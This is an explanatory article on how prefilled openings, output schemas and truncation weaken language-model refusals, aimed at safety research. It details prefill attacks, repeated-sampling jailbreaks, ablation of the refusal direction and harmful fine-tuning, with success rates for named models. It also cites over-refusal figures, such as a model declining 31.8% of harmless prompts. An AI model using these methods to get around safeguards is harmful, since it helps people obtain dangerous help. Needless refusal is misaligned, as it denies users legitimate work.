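# How prefilled openings, required formats and truncation change what language models say and when they refuse

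## What are the ways to constrain a model's output?

A large language model is a neural network that writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Developers who build software on such a model constrain its output, for example because their program has to parse the replies or because they pay by the token and want short ones. They can write the first words of the reply themselves, ask for a certain format, block every token that would break the format, or cut the reply off at a set length.

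These habits matter for AI safety because companies also train their models to refuse harmful requests. A refusal is usually written in ordinary prose at the start of the reply, so a constraint on how a reply starts, what form it takes or how long it runs can make a refusal less likely, and some constraints make one impossible.

### How a model writes a reply, and how it learns to refuse

At each step, the model takes all the text so far as input and computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, written P(next token | prompt, reply so far). Software picks one token, appends it and runs the model again. The probability of a whole reply is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each computed at its own step. The reply so far is part of the input even if the model didn't generate it.

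The software can pick tokens greedily, always taking the most probable one, so that the same prompt gives the same reply. More often, it samples tokens at random in proportion to their probabilities, and a setting called the temperature makes unlikely tokens rarer or more common. With sampling, the same request can be refused the first time and answered the second.

A language model receives a conversation as a single sequence of tokens. Hugging Face, a company that hosts openly released models, describes how messages are converted into this sequence in its guide *Chat templates*. A chat template inserts special tokens that mark where each message begins and ends and whose turn it is. The last of these usually opens the assistant's turn, and the model continues from there. If the software leaves that marker out, the model may continue the user's message instead of replying to it.

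Nothing in this process produces refusals by itself. Pretraining on a huge body of text yields a model that continues harmful text as readily as any other. Safety training comes afterwards, and its simplest form is imitation. Developers collect harmful prompts, pair each with a polite refusal, mix the pairs into ordinary question-and-answer data and adjust the model to minimise

L = −Σ log P(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁),

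where x is the prompt and y₁, y₂ and so on are the tokens of the example reply. Minimising this sum raises the probability of each token of the refusal, given the prompt and the earlier tokens of that same refusal.

Training a model to refuse harmful prompts takes surprisingly few examples. In *Discern Truth from Falsehood*, Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained three small models from 2024 on 20,000 ordinary examples and 1,000 refusals. Two of the models then refused more than 90% of harmful prompts, and the smallest refused more than 75%. The training also caused false refusals, in which a model declines a harmless request. The models turned down over 20% of prompts that only look dangerous, such as a question about how to "kill" a Python process, which means to stop a program. Lu and colleagues' explanation is that the model represents harmful prompts and harmless ones with the same wording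 similarly, so training it to refuse the harmful ones also changes its replies to the harmless ones.

Developers can also train a model on pairs of replies, teaching it to prefer the safer one, or on written chains of reasoning that justify refusing. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (Nguyen, Dras and Naseem, 2026) compared these two methods with plain imitation on three open models of 8 to 9 billion parameters. "Shallow alignment" is the researchers' term for safety training that mainly changes the first few tokens of a reply. Training on reasoning chains changed how all three models compute a refusal internally. No method achieved all three of the researchers' goals, which were refusal that does not depend on a few fragile components, no loss of general ability, and behaviour that small edits can correct.

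### Four constraints on one request

Suppose a user asks a model to extract the sender's name and the date from Maria Keller's letter to her landlord. The letter is dated 3 March 2026 in the heading but 8 March under her signature. A careful reply would give her name and both dates, and point out that the dates disagree. This reply can be constrained in several ways. A format instruction changes the task, a prefill changes the text that the model continues, constrained decoding changes which tokens are allowed, and truncation changes how much text the model writes or the user keeps.

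A request to "answer in JSON" (a plain-text format of labelled fields that programs can read) is a format instruction. It changes the prompt but leaves every token possible. The model will probably write an opening brace and the two fields, and may add a sentence about the dates below them. It could also decline in prose, for example because the letter names a private person. According to Anthropic's *Structured outputs*, part of the documentation for its Claude models, even carefully worded instructions sometimes produce broken JSON or a missing field. Models have become better at following format instructions, though, and Anthropic's *Prompting best practices* now advises developers to try an instruction first. A forced choice, which asks the model to pick from listed options and offers no way to decline, is usually a format instruction too, because only its wording keeps the model to the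 list.

A prefill is text that the developer places at the start of the model's reply. For the letter, it might be an opening brace, the label "name" and a quotation mark. The software sends this as an unfinished assistant message, without the token that would end it, so the model continues the same message. Hugging Face uses almost exactly this opening as its example. The most probable next token is now the start of Maria Keller's name. Neither an introductory sentence nor a refusal can come before the JSON, but every token is still allowed after the prefill. The model could close the JSON and add its note about the dates, or it could write an objection where the name belongs. Declining is still possible but less probable, and it takes experiments to measure how much less.

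Many recent models write out reasoning for themselves before the final answer. Prefilling the answer can also make these models skip that reasoning, as Hugging Face notes. If the prefill is placed in the reasoning instead, the model can continue reasoning from there.

Prefilling was once routine advice. Anthropic's *Prefill Claude's response for greater output control*, a guide from the time of Claude 3.5, recommended prefilling a single opening brace to make the model skip its preamble, and some developers used prefills to get around unnecessary refusals. Anthropic has since withdrawn the feature, and from Claude 4.6 on, its service returns an error if a request ends in a prefill. Anyone who runs an open-weight model, whose files are public, can still prefill it.

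Constrained decoding is stricter, because the model cannot produce output that breaks the required format. The developer supplies a schema, a formal description of the fields and values that the output may contain. At each step the software blocks every token that would break the schema, and the model chooses from the rest. A schema for the letter could require two fields, a name in free text and a date in a fixed format, and forbid any others. The reply then cannot begin with "I'm sorry" or "Here is the information". The model could still put an objection in the name field, which accepts any text. The date field accepts only a date, so the model must give 3 March or 8 March there without comment. A developer who wants the warning has to add a third field for remarks.

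Whether a model can refuse when its output must fit a schema depends on how the developer or the service has set it up. Willison's *OpenAI structured outputs*, from 2024, describes how tools for open models, such as jsonformer and llama.cpp, restrict each next token to those that fit the schema. With these tools, the output has a place for a refusal only if the schema provides one. The large commercial services have added ways for the model to refuse. OpenAI's *Introducing Structured Outputs in the API* describes a separate refusal value, which signals to the developer's program that the model refused and will not return matching JSON. On Anthropic's service, a refusal takes precedence over the schema.

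Services often combine several constraints. When a developer sends a schema, Anthropic's service also adds a description of the format to the prompt, which is a format instruction. It applies the schema only to the final answer and leaves the reasoning stage unconstrained. OpenAI's *Structured Outputs* distinguishes full schemas from the older "JSON mode", which guarantees valid JSON but no particular fields, so a JSON object containing only an apology would pass.

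Truncation means cutting short a reply, or the reasoning before it. If the developer sets a very low token limit, the reply about the letter may break off after "Maria Keller", with no date and no closing brace, and a program that expects JSON will fail to read it. A stop rule that ends the reply at the closing brace leaves the JSON complete but drops any sentence about the conflicting dates that would have followed. Truncation does not prevent a refusal at the start, since "I can't help with that" fits within almost any limit, but it removes whatever comes late in a reply, which often includes warnings. Anthropic's *Stop reasons and fallback* lists the labels its service uses to report why a reply ended, including a natural end, the token limit, a stop rule and a refusal. A developer who checks the label can tell a short answer from one that was cut off.

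### How researchers measure refusal

Any claim that a constraint weakens refusal depends on how researchers count refusals. The simplest method is to search replies for stock phrases such as "I'm sorry" and count every reply without one as harmful help. Mu (2026), in *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators*, calls this a weak proxy, because a reply can avoid the stock phrases and still contain nothing useful. Output constraints make the method less reliable. Early studies checked only how a reply began, and if the tester has prefilled the beginning, every reply counts as harmful help. Searching the text can also miss refusals that are recorded elsewhere. On Anthropic's service, the refusal label comes from safety classifiers, programs that screen for harmful content, so a test based only on the reply's text will miss it.

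A better method gives the request and the reply to a second language model and asks it to judge. Human labels are the standard, but they are too slow and expensive for the thousands of replies in a typical study. Mu compared six automated judges with human labels on two sets of replies. The best, JADES, breaks each request into sub-questions and scores the reply on each one. It agreed with the human labels on 92.3% of the first set and 95.2% of the second. JailbreakBench, which asks a model for one overall verdict, agreed on 85.5% of the second set. But only 73 of that set's 330 replies were real successes, so a judge that always answered "failed" would have agreed on 78%. About a third of the replies that JailbreakBench counted as successes were not.

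The choice of judge can reverse a result. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) tested eight attacks (methods of getting round refusal) on three small open models. They scored the replies with three judges: phrase matching, a trained classifier and a language model given written scoring criteria. The table gives the attack success rate, which is the share of harmful requests that obtained harmful help.

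| Attack | Phrase matching | Trained classifier | Model as judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation into rare languages | 96.0% | 62.7% | 2.7% |
| Fictional framing | 66.0% | 0% | 37.3% |
| Persuasive rewording | 62.0% | 6.7% | 52.7% |
| Mean of all eight attacks | 68.3% | 20.0% | 26.8% |

Translation is the strongest of the eight attacks by the first two measures and the weakest by the third. Nguyen and colleagues read a selection of 50 replies from one model and found that 31 only translated the request back into English, without using a refusal phrase or giving any help. The study had no human labels for individual replies, so it doesn't show which judge was right in the other rows.

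The number of tries matters as much. If each try succeeds independently with probability p, at least one of K tries succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)^K. When p is 1%, 90 tries give about a 60% chance of at least one success. Nguyen and colleagues showed this effect on Llama 2, a 2023 model. They sent it 50 harmful requests once each in their plain wording, and it gave no harmful help by any of the three measures. When they sent each request 100 times, at the default temperature of a common program for running models, the model judge found at least one harmful reply to half of the requests. The true figure may be lower, because the judge had 100 chances per request to mistake a harmless reply for a harmful one.

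Published comparisons of attacks have ignored how many replies were sampled per request. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) examined a well-known paper that reported a success rate of 89% for its own attack and 31% for a rival. The paper took the best of 392 replies to each request for its own attack, but only one reply for the rival. They also sent 160 unaltered requests to Llama 2, 50 times each at a very high temperature, and counted a success on 83% of the requests. The best attack in an earlier study of the same model scored 88%, with a slightly different judge.

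Their formula for judge error matters most for recent models, which rarely give harmful help. The judge's expected reported rate is TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α), where α is the true rate of harmful answers, TPR is the share of harmful answers that the judge catches, and FPR is the share of other answers that it wrongly counts as harmful. JADES had an FPR of 5.8% on Mu's first set. If that carried over and the judge caught every harmful answer, a model that gives harmful help on 1% of requests would appear to do so on nearly 7%.

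Results for newer open models can still be informative when a paper states its method. *How I Aligned Your Model* (Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag, 2026) took one greedy reply per request and used the model GPT-OSS-Safeguard-120B as the judge. On 200 harmful requests in English, with no constraint on the output, the attack success rate was 0.5% for Qwen3.5-27B, 6.5% for Gemma-4-31B and 13% for the older Llama-3.3-70B. The 0.5% rate is a single request, so the judge raised at most one false alarm on Qwen3.5-27B's replies. These figures cover one try per request, and the calculation for repeated tries applies to them too.

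A model can also have a low attack success rate because it refuses too much. GPT-OSS-20B gave no harmful help on the same 200 requests, but it refused 31.8% of harmless prompts built from the same sentence patterns, while Qwen3.5-27B refused 3.5%. Some of these refusals may have been reasonable, because when Neuwinger and colleagues had safety experts check the labels, the experts agreed with 91% of the "harmful" labels but only 65% of the "harmless" ones.

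## Why do the first words of a reply influence the rest?

A prefill works because a language model has no record of who wrote each part of a reply, so it computes the next token the same way whether it generated the preceding words or a developer typed them. If the reply so far reads "The three main causes are", a list of causes is by far the most probable continuation in either case.

Models learn this dependence in pretraining, because the start of a human-written document is good evidence about the rest: a text that opens like a recipe usually continues as one. Training a model to act as an assistant then narrows the possible continuations much further. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) measures this with a "branching factor", exp(H), where H is the average entropy per token. A branching factor of 12 means that the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 12 equally likely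 tokens. Assistant training typically reduced the factor two- to fivefold over a whole reply, and by as much as tenfold, from 12 to 1.2, at the first positions. The factor usually kept falling as the reply went on.

A few words can set off this narrowing. *LLM Probability Concentration* (2025) let a pretrained model of 70 billion parameters write, while a much smaller assistant model supplied a single word wherever the large model's predictions were uncertain. The small model had less knowledge than the large one, so its words could add little except style. The result suggests that a handful of stylistic words steers a pretrained model into the narrow range of continuations typical of assistants. So opening words influence replies in general, harmless ones as well as refusals.

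### Can a model tell that the words are not its own?

A model's only clue that it did not write a text is the text itself, which may differ from what it would have written. Larger models can detect this difference. In *From Simulation to Enaction*, G. and Lindsey (2026) had five assistant models answer the same 20 prompts and measured how confidently each model predicted every reply, token by token. Each model had lower entropy on its own replies than on those of the other four. The gap was close to zero in models of about 2 billion parameters and largest at about 70 billion. The pretrained version of Llama-3.1-70B, which had no assistant training, did not show this gap.

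G. and Lindsey also gave Llama-3.1-70B open prompts, such as asking it to think of a food and explain why it is interesting. Across 50 replies, the assistant version chose the same topic far more often than the pretrained version did, which suggests that it settles on a topic before it writes the first token. When a short prefill forced a different topic, the assistant version's continuation had higher entropy, measured up to the 300th token. When asked directly, it could often report that someone else had written the start of its answer.

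A model can recognise a prefill without resisting it. Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, tested both recognition and resistance with harmless either-or questions, such as whether a model prefers indie games or blockbusters. They avoided harmful topics because a model might reject a harmful prefill for its content, without recognising that someone else wrote it. They first found questions on which each model had a stable preference, then inserted text that argued for the opposite choice. When they asked Claude Opus 4.5 afterwards, it identified between 9% and 35% of these insertions, depending on where the text stood, and never mistook its own text for an insertion. Prompts designed to bring out this ability raised detection to 95% for text inserted into the model's reasoning.

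Across all the models, the correlation between detecting inserted text and departing from it was only 0.08. In one version of the test, Wang and colleagues prefilled about the first 25 words of Opus 4.5's answer. In 28% of cases, the model followed the prefill but also identified it as foreign. In 12%, it returned to its own preference without identifying the prefill as foreign. An unfamiliar style mainly affected detection, while a conflict with the model's own preference mainly affected whether it departed from the prefill.

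This complicates safety tests that rely on prefills, some of which insert a record of earlier misbehaviour and check whether the model continues to misbehave. When Wang and colleagues asked Opus 4.5 about such records, it disowned 88% of them, so it may behave well in these tests partly because it recognises the insertion. But they had no genuine records of the same kind for comparison, and in some other tests hidden formatting tags left by the testing software helped reveal the insertion.

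### A worked example with two types of reply

A small calculation shows why some openings almost decide what follows and others hardly matter. Suppose a model refuses a certain harmful request with probability 0.98 and complies with probability 0.02. Suppose also that a certain opening begins 50% of its compliant replies but only 0.01% of its refusals. Bayes' rule then gives the probability that a reply with this opening goes on to comply:

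P(comply | opening) = (0.02 × 0.50) / (0.02 × 0.50 + 0.98 × 0.0001) ≈ 0.99.

Fixing the opening raises compliance from 2% to about 99%. An opening that begins 5% of compliant replies and 1% of refusals does much less:

P(comply | opening) = (0.02 × 0.05) / (0.02 × 0.05 + 0.98 × 0.01) ≈ 0.09.

An opening's effect depends on how many times more often it begins a compliant reply than a refusal. This ratio multiplies the odds of compliance, which start at 1 to 49. It is 5,000 for the strong opening and 5 for the weak one. An opening can have a high ratio without expressing agreement. If a model nearly always refuses in prose, its refusals rarely begin with a brace, so starting with a brace can be strong evidence of compliance.

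A higher refusal rate gives only limited protection against prefilling. If the model refused 99.9% of the time, and the strong opening stayed as common as before within compliant replies and within refusals, prefilling that opening would still raise compliance from 0.1% to about 83%.

Bayes' rule applies literally here. A language model assigns a probability to every complete reply. Once a reply has begun, the probability of a continuation is the total probability of the replies that begin and continue that way, divided by the total probability of all replies with that beginning. The calculation would be exact if it used the model's true frequencies and the sampling were unchanged.

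Sorting replies into two types is a simplification, because it assumes that a reply that opens like a compliant one will almost always go on to comply. This assumption fails when a model has learned to switch to a refusal partway through. Developers can teach this with examples that begin with harmful text and then switch to a refusal. If the model does this 95% of the time after the strong opening, it gives harmful help in about 5% of cases, not 99%. Without a prefill, it may behave much as it did before, because it rarely writes such an opening by itself. Tests without a prefill can therefore find the same refusal rate in two models that behave in opposite ways after one.

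### The origin of "shallow alignment"

*The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* (2023) found that assistant training changes few tokens. It compared assistant models with the pretrained models behind them, and at most positions both ranked the same token first. The differences fell mainly on early tokens and on stylistic ones, including safety disclaimers. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, worked out what this means for refusal and introduced the idea of shallow alignment.

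Their main measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which expresses how far one probability distribution departs from another. They computed it separately for each position k in a reply:

Dₖ = Σᵥ p_aligned(v | x, y₁ … yₖ₋₁) × log [ p_aligned(v | x, y₁ … yₖ₋₁) / p_base(v | x, y₁ … yₖ₋₁) ].

Here x is the prompt, y₁ … yₖ₋₁ is the reply before position k, and v runs over every token in the vocabulary. The pretrained model gives the probabilities p_base, and the same model after safety training gives p_aligned. Dₖ is zero where the two models assign the same probabilities. In an invented example with only two possible tokens, if the safety-trained model gives one of them 98% and the pretrained model gives it 10%, Dₖ is about 2.2 with natural logarithms.

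To see how the models differ in the middle of a harmful answer, Qi and colleagues had a version of GPT-3.5 without working safeguards answer 330 harmful requests from the HEx-PHI benchmark. They then computed Dₖ along these fixed answers for Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B. The divergence was much higher over the first few tokens than later. Safety training had made the beginning of a harmful answer improbable, but once a reply contained several tokens of one, the safety-trained model predicted the rest much as the pretrained model did.

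The refusals were just as uniform. Llama-2-7B-Chat began 96.1% of its replies to the harmful requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize", and Gemma's assistant version began 96.7% with "I am unable". By the reasoning in the worked example, when a model opens nearly every refusal with the same phrase, almost any other opening is strong evidence of compliance.

Qi and colleagues then showed that starting a reply with a refusal greatly reduces harmful output, even in models with no safety training. The pretrained Llama-2-7B gave harmful output on 68.6% of the requests, but only 2.1% when they prefilled its reply with "I apologize, but I cannot". For the pretrained Gemma-7B, the rate fell from 85.4% to 1.0%. With "I apologize" alone, it was 14% for both models. This fits the Bayes example, because people often apologise and then help, but they rarely help after writing "but I cannot". Both models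 had already learned in pretraining how a refusal continues, so safety training could prevent much of the harmful output just by making them start one.

The opposite test gave the safety-trained models the beginning of a harmful answer. The share of harmful replies rose from near zero to over 50%. For Llama-2-7B-Chat, it was 42% after 5 prefilled tokens, 52% after 10 and 57% after 40, so most of the effect came from the first five. After 40 tokens, GPT-4, which judged the replies, still rated 43% of them as not harmful.

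Further training can also undo refusal by changing the model's probabilities for the first few tokens of a reply. When Qi and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful examples, harmful output rose from 1.5% to 22.4% after two steps, 76.4% after four and 87.9% after six. The probabilities changed most at the first few tokens. A second experiment gives stronger evidence that these early changes caused the rise. They repeated the training with a penalty that kept the probabilities of the first five tokens much closer to their original values than those of later tokens. Harmful output then reached only 4.6%, compared with 88.9% after ordinary training on the same examples.

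Harmless training data can have a similar but weaker effect. After training on dialogue summaries, Llama-2-7B-Chat gave harmful output on 23.4% of the requests, while Gemma's rate stayed at about 2%.

Shallow alignment also helps explain why repeating a request can get past a refusal without a prefill. With random sampling, the software sometimes picks a first token that doesn't begin a refusal. The model then continues from that token as it would from a prefill.

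### Why ordinary training leaves the gap

Qi and colleagues argue that ordinary training data don't teach a model to refuse after it has begun a harmful reply. In imitation training, people write the example replies, and nobody naturally writes half of a harmful answer and then refuses to finish it. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own replies and receives a score for each. Once it opens nearly every reply to a harmful request with a refusal, it hardly ever produces a harmful opening, so training rarely penalises what would follow one.

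An extreme case makes the problem clear. Split the probability of a harmful reply h into its first token and the rest:

P(h | x) = P(h₁ | x) × P(h₂ … hₙ | x, h₁).

Training can make this product zero by reducing only the first factor to zero and leaving the second at 1. The model then never produces h by itself. But if someone prefills h₁, the first factor no longer applies, and the model is certain to write the rest of the harmful reply.

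*When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (Lyu, Cai and colleagues, 2026) adds an explanation based on how strongly each token affects training. Imitation training raises the score of each token in the example, which is the number the model converts into a probability. If the model already gives the token probability p, the strength of this push is proportional to 1 − p, so a token with p = 0.05 is pushed 19 times as strongly as one with p = 0.95. Before safety training, a model gives a low probability to the opening of a refusal but can predict much of what follows, so most of the learning happens at the opening.

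Lyu and colleagues prove a theorem to this effect for imitation training and for a common method that trains on pairs of preferred and rejected replies. The theorem assumes that the pretrained model predicts the later tokens with near certainty. Their measurements support a weaker version. On 256 harmful requests, each with a refusal and a harmful answer, the pretrained Llama-2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B gave the next token a sharply higher probability after the first few positions. But the researchers say that a probability around 0.5 already counts as high in ordinary language. At p = 0.5, the training push is still half of its maximum, so training changes the predictions of later tokens less than those of early ones, but still considerably.

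Their explanation also implies that the beginning of a reply has no special status, because the model tends to stay consistent with whatever the reply already contains. Lyu and colleagues found that harmful text could redirect a reply even after a model had begun to refuse.

*Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) attributes the influence of the first words to token order. An early token is part of the input for every later prediction, so the parameters that shape it receive training signal from many terms of the loss. The signal for late tokens is weaker and passes through a longer context.

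These explanations are compatible, but the missing-examples explanation has the most direct support. When Qi and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B-Chat further on examples that start harmfully and then refuse, harmful output after a prefill fell from 42–57% to 2.8–4.5%. The retrained model can turn back after a harmful opening, a possibility the two-type calculation leaves out. The result also fits Lyu and colleagues' account, since a refusal in the middle of a harmful answer is a surprising continuation and produces a strong push.

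### How far the diagnosis holds in 2026

Qi and colleagues studied models from 2023 and early 2024. *ShallowDefend* (October 2026) still describes shallow alignment as a known property of current models, but cites their study as the evidence. Its own experiment shows that safety training doesn't have to produce shallow alignment. The model learns to write an assessment of the request and commit to a decision before replying. The KL divergence due to safety training is then spread over the assessment, peaks near the decision and fades afterwards.

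The broadest measurements on newer models come from FAR.AI, a non-profit research institute. In *Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks*, Struppek, Gleave and Pelrine (2026) tested 50 open-weight models released by six providers by the end of 2025, mainly on 179 clearly harmful requests. Every model gave harmful help after some prefills, and the reported attack success rate was close to 100% for nearly all of them. Larger models were generally no more resistant than smaller ones from the same family, and in one family of Qwen3 reasoning models they were less resistant.

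Some reasoning models did better. The table shows four of the models, with and without prefills. "Best five" divides the 115 tries per request into 23 groups of five and gives the rate for the most successful group. "Any of 115" counts a request as a success if at least one of the 115 replies gave harmful help.

| Model | Best five, no prefill | Best five, prefill | Any of 115, no prefill | Any of 115, prefill |
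|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (671B) | 53.6% | 96.1% | 83.2% | 99.4% |
| Qwen3-Next Instruct | 5.6% | 87.2% | 7.3% | 97.2% |
| Qwen3-Next Thinking | 0.6% | 32.4% | 0.6% | 75.4% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.6% | 17.3% | 0.6% | 25.1% |

DeepSeek-R1, Qwen3-Next Thinking and GPT-OSS-120B all write out their reasoning first, so a reasoning stage alone does not explain the resistance. But GPT-OSS-120B's resistance did depend on that stage. The figures in the table come from prefills in the reasoning. When the model answered without reasoning, the any-of-115 rate was 29.6% with no prefill and 100% with one. Skipping the reasoning weakened refusal even without a prefill, and adding a prefill removed what was left.

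In several reasoning models, including DeepSeek-R1 and the Qwen3 models, the harmful text appeared almost entirely in the reasoning, and the models often refused in the final answer. Struppek and colleagues counted these cases as successful attacks. This is reasonable for open-weight models, whose users can read the reasoning, but a service that hides the reasoning would show its users only the refusal. The refusals also show that these models often stopped complying, though too late to prevent harm.

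There is less evidence for the newest commercial models. Outside researchers can't repeat such tests on Anthropic's current models, which no longer accept prefills, and the results for Claude Opus 4.5 concern harmless preferences. Researchers can also look for changes inside a model when someone chooses the first words of its reply, as the next section discusses.

### What 115 tries do to a success rate

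A rate close to 100% can mean much less than it seems to. If each independent try succeeds 5% of the time, the earlier formula for repeated tries gives, for 115 tries,

1 − 0.95¹¹⁵ ≈ 0.997.

So a model could refuse 19 times out of 20 and still have an any-of-115 rate of 99.7%. That rate doesn't show that a typical prefill works.

Struppek and colleagues also sent each request 115 times without a prefill, because repeated plain requests might succeed as often as prefilled ones. DeepSeek-R1 gave harmful help at least once on 99.4% of the requests with prefills, but it also did so on 83.2% without them. For Qwen3-Next Thinking, prefills raised the count from 1 request out of 179 to 135, a difference that repetition alone cannot explain. The effect of prefilling is therefore much easier to see in Qwen3-Next Thinking, even though DeepSeek-R1 has the higher rate with prefills.

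The any-of-115 rate understates the effect of prefilling on a model that was already vulnerable, because the baseline is already high and no rate can rise above 100%. For DeepSeek-R1, prefilling adds only 16 percentage points with 115 tries, but more than 42 in the best group of five tries, from 53.6% to 96.1%.

Real tries are also neither independent nor equally likely to succeed. Suppose one set has 100 requests that each succeed 5% of the time, and another has five requests that always succeed and 95 that never do. A single try succeeds on 5% of requests on average in both sets. With 115 tries per request, at least one try succeeds on 99.7% of requests in the first set, but still only 5% in the second.

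DeepSeek-R1's baseline results imply that the model answered some requests often and others almost never. If every request had the same chance of success, a rate of 83.2% over 115 tries would mean about 1.5% per try. Five tries would then succeed on about 7.5% of requests, and even the best of 23 groups would be unlikely to far exceed 12%. The actual figure was 53.6%. Chouldechova and colleagues found the same pattern in two Llama 2 models. On 100 harmful prompts, the average success rate of a single reply stayed near 20% at most sampling settings. The share of prompts with at least one success in 49 replies still rose with the temperature, because more prompts went from almost no chance of success to a small one.

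Struppek and colleagues counted a reply as harmful only if two judge models agreed, which limits the false alarms that build up over many tries. For Qwen3-Next Instruct without a prefill, one of the judges, Qwen3Guard, flagged at least one of the 115 replies on 69.8% of the requests, and requiring agreement reduced that to 7.3%. Repeated sampling also finds real failures. Nguyen and colleagues' model judge reported success on half of their requests after 100 plain repetitions, and when they inspected the replies themselves, they put the rate at roughly 42%.

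Some researchers instead study how reliably an attack works. *The Great Pretender* (2026) defines the success rate in terms of the number of evaluations and requires a prompt to succeed repeatedly. A prompt that works half the time has only about a one-in-a-thousand chance of passing ten tests in a row. A stricter standard can therefore sharply lower the reported rate, even though the attack and the model are the same.

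The relevant rate depends on who is using the model. Someone who runs an open-weight model on their own computer can try a harmful request 115 times and keep the best reply, and the any-of-115 rate describes that risk. A developer whose program prefills an opening brace for every user needs to know how often a single reply goes wrong, which the FAR.AI table does not show. Qi and colleagues scored one reply per request, so their results are more relevant to the developer, but they tested a model from 2023 with prefills taken from harmful answers.

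## Does a model still recognise a harmful request when its opening is fixed?

When a prefill leads a model to answer a harmful request, the model may no longer recognise the harm, or it may recognise the harm and answer anyway. The reply looks the same in both cases, so researchers examine the numbers the model computes while producing each token. This evidence, most of it from small open models, suggests that the model still recognises the harm.

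### Activations, probes and the refusal direction

A language model processes text in layers. For every token it keeps a long list of numbers, the token's activations, and each layer adds its results to those numbers. Within a layer, attention brings in information from earlier tokens, and a small network called an MLP transforms each token's numbers separately. After the last layer, the model converts the latest token's activations into probabilities for the next token.

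A linear probe is a simple classifier that takes a model's activations as input. It multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a score between 0 and 1. Researchers fit the weights on labelled examples, such as harmful and harmless requests. If the probe then sorts new requests correctly, the activations contain enough information to tell the two groups apart. In this research, "recognising" harm means only that the activations contain this information. A probe can't show whether the model uses it.

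To find out, researchers have to change the activations and see whether the behaviour changes. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, did this with 13 open models of up to 72 billion parameters. They ran each model on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions and took the difference between the average activations:

r = (1/|H|) Σ x(t), over t in H, − (1/|N|) Σ x(t), over t in N.

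H is the set of harmful instructions, N is the set of harmless ones, and x(t) stands for the activations on instruction t at one layer and one token. Arditi and colleagues computed r for every layer and every template token after the instruction. They took the model's refusal direction to be the r that best controlled refusal on a separate set of instructions.

Adding r to the activations made the models refuse harmless instructions. One declined to list the health benefits of yoga, on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous. To remove the direction instead, they subtracted whatever part of the activations lay along it:

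x′ = x − (r̂ · x) r̂,

where r̂ is r scaled to length 1. With two numbers instead of thousands, take r̂ = (0.6, 0.8) and x = (2, 1). Then r̂ · x = 2, and the subtraction leaves (0.8, −0.6), which has no part along r̂. When they did this at every layer and every token, the models largely stopped refusing harmful instructions.

Later work has found more than one refusal direction. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) computed separate directions for 11 kinds of refusal, such as refusals for safety reasons and for lack of ability. The directions differed, but adding them had much the same effect on behaviour. *Minionese* (2026) summarises other work in which whole families of directions can control refusal. The original direction is still convenient, and *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) uses it to study multiple-choice questions, the subject of the next section.

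### Is harmfulness separate from refusal?

Models refuse most harmful instructions and accept most harmless ones, so the difference between the two averages in the formula for r could represent harmfulness, refusal or a mixture. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) distinguished between the two by using harmful instructions that a model accepted and harmless ones that it refused.

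One study compared activations at the last token of the instruction and at the last token of the whole prompt, which comes after the template's closing markers. When a model accepted a harmful instruction, the activations at the end of the instruction resembled those for other harmful instructions, but at the end of the prompt they resembled those for other accepted instructions. The activations therefore seem to reflect harmfulness first and the decision to refuse a few tokens later.

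Zhao and colleagues also computed a harmfulness direction from the end of the instruction. Adding either this direction or the refusal direction made models refuse harmless instructions. To tell the two apart, the researchers added a question to each harmless instruction, asking whether the prompt could cause harm, and told the model to answer "Certainly" or "No". Adding the harmfulness direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left it at "No".

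The first result is good evidence that the harmfulness direction affects the model's judgement. The second is harder to interpret, because "No" can also express refusal. A direction that only made refusal words more likely would produce "No" whatever the model judged. A reader raised a related objection in a comment on the LessWrong forum version of *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, and the researchers replied that the direction may work shallowly, by directly eliciting refusal tokens.

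Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, found that harm probes learn trigger words and the typical phrasing of instructions, and do poorly on requests from other sources. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026), the harm direction's reading at the end of an instruction depended largely on the instruction's last token in 71 of 75 training runs. A high harm score is therefore weak evidence that a model recognises a harmful request until someone has checked whether the wording alone explains the score.

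### What a prefill cannot change

*Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (Kwon, 2026), by an independent researcher, is the most detailed study of what happens inside a model during a prefill. It starts from the fact that language models compute each token's activations only from that token and the ones before it. A prefill comes after the prompt, so it cannot change what the model computed there. A probe on the prompt therefore gives exactly the same score with or without a prefill. This also matters for monitors that read the prompt, a defence that a later section covers.

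No experiment is needed to establish this. The open question was whether the model had strongly represented the harm in the requests it answered, or had mainly answered requests with weak harm scores. Kwon trained a probe to distinguish ordinary instructions from harmful requests in AdvBench, a widely used test set from 2023. The probe read the last token of the prompt, and the prefill was a short phrase of agreement.

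| Model | Refusal, no prefill | Refusal, prefill | Mean harm score, answered harmful requests | Mean harm score, harmless requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 100% | 3% | 0.975 | 0.055 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 98% | 5% | 0.981 | 0.048 |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | 63% | 0% | 0.958 | 0.044 |
| Phi-3-mini (3.8B) | 100% | 0% | 0.907 | 0.122 |

Larger models kept more of their refusals. With the same prefill, refusal fell from 98% to 24% in Qwen2.5-7B and from 100% to 15% in the 14-billion-parameter Phi-3-medium. Kwon detected refusals by phrase matching, but also checked a sample of Qwen2.5-1.5B's replies by hand. Of 48 replies without a refusal phrase, 45 were harmful.

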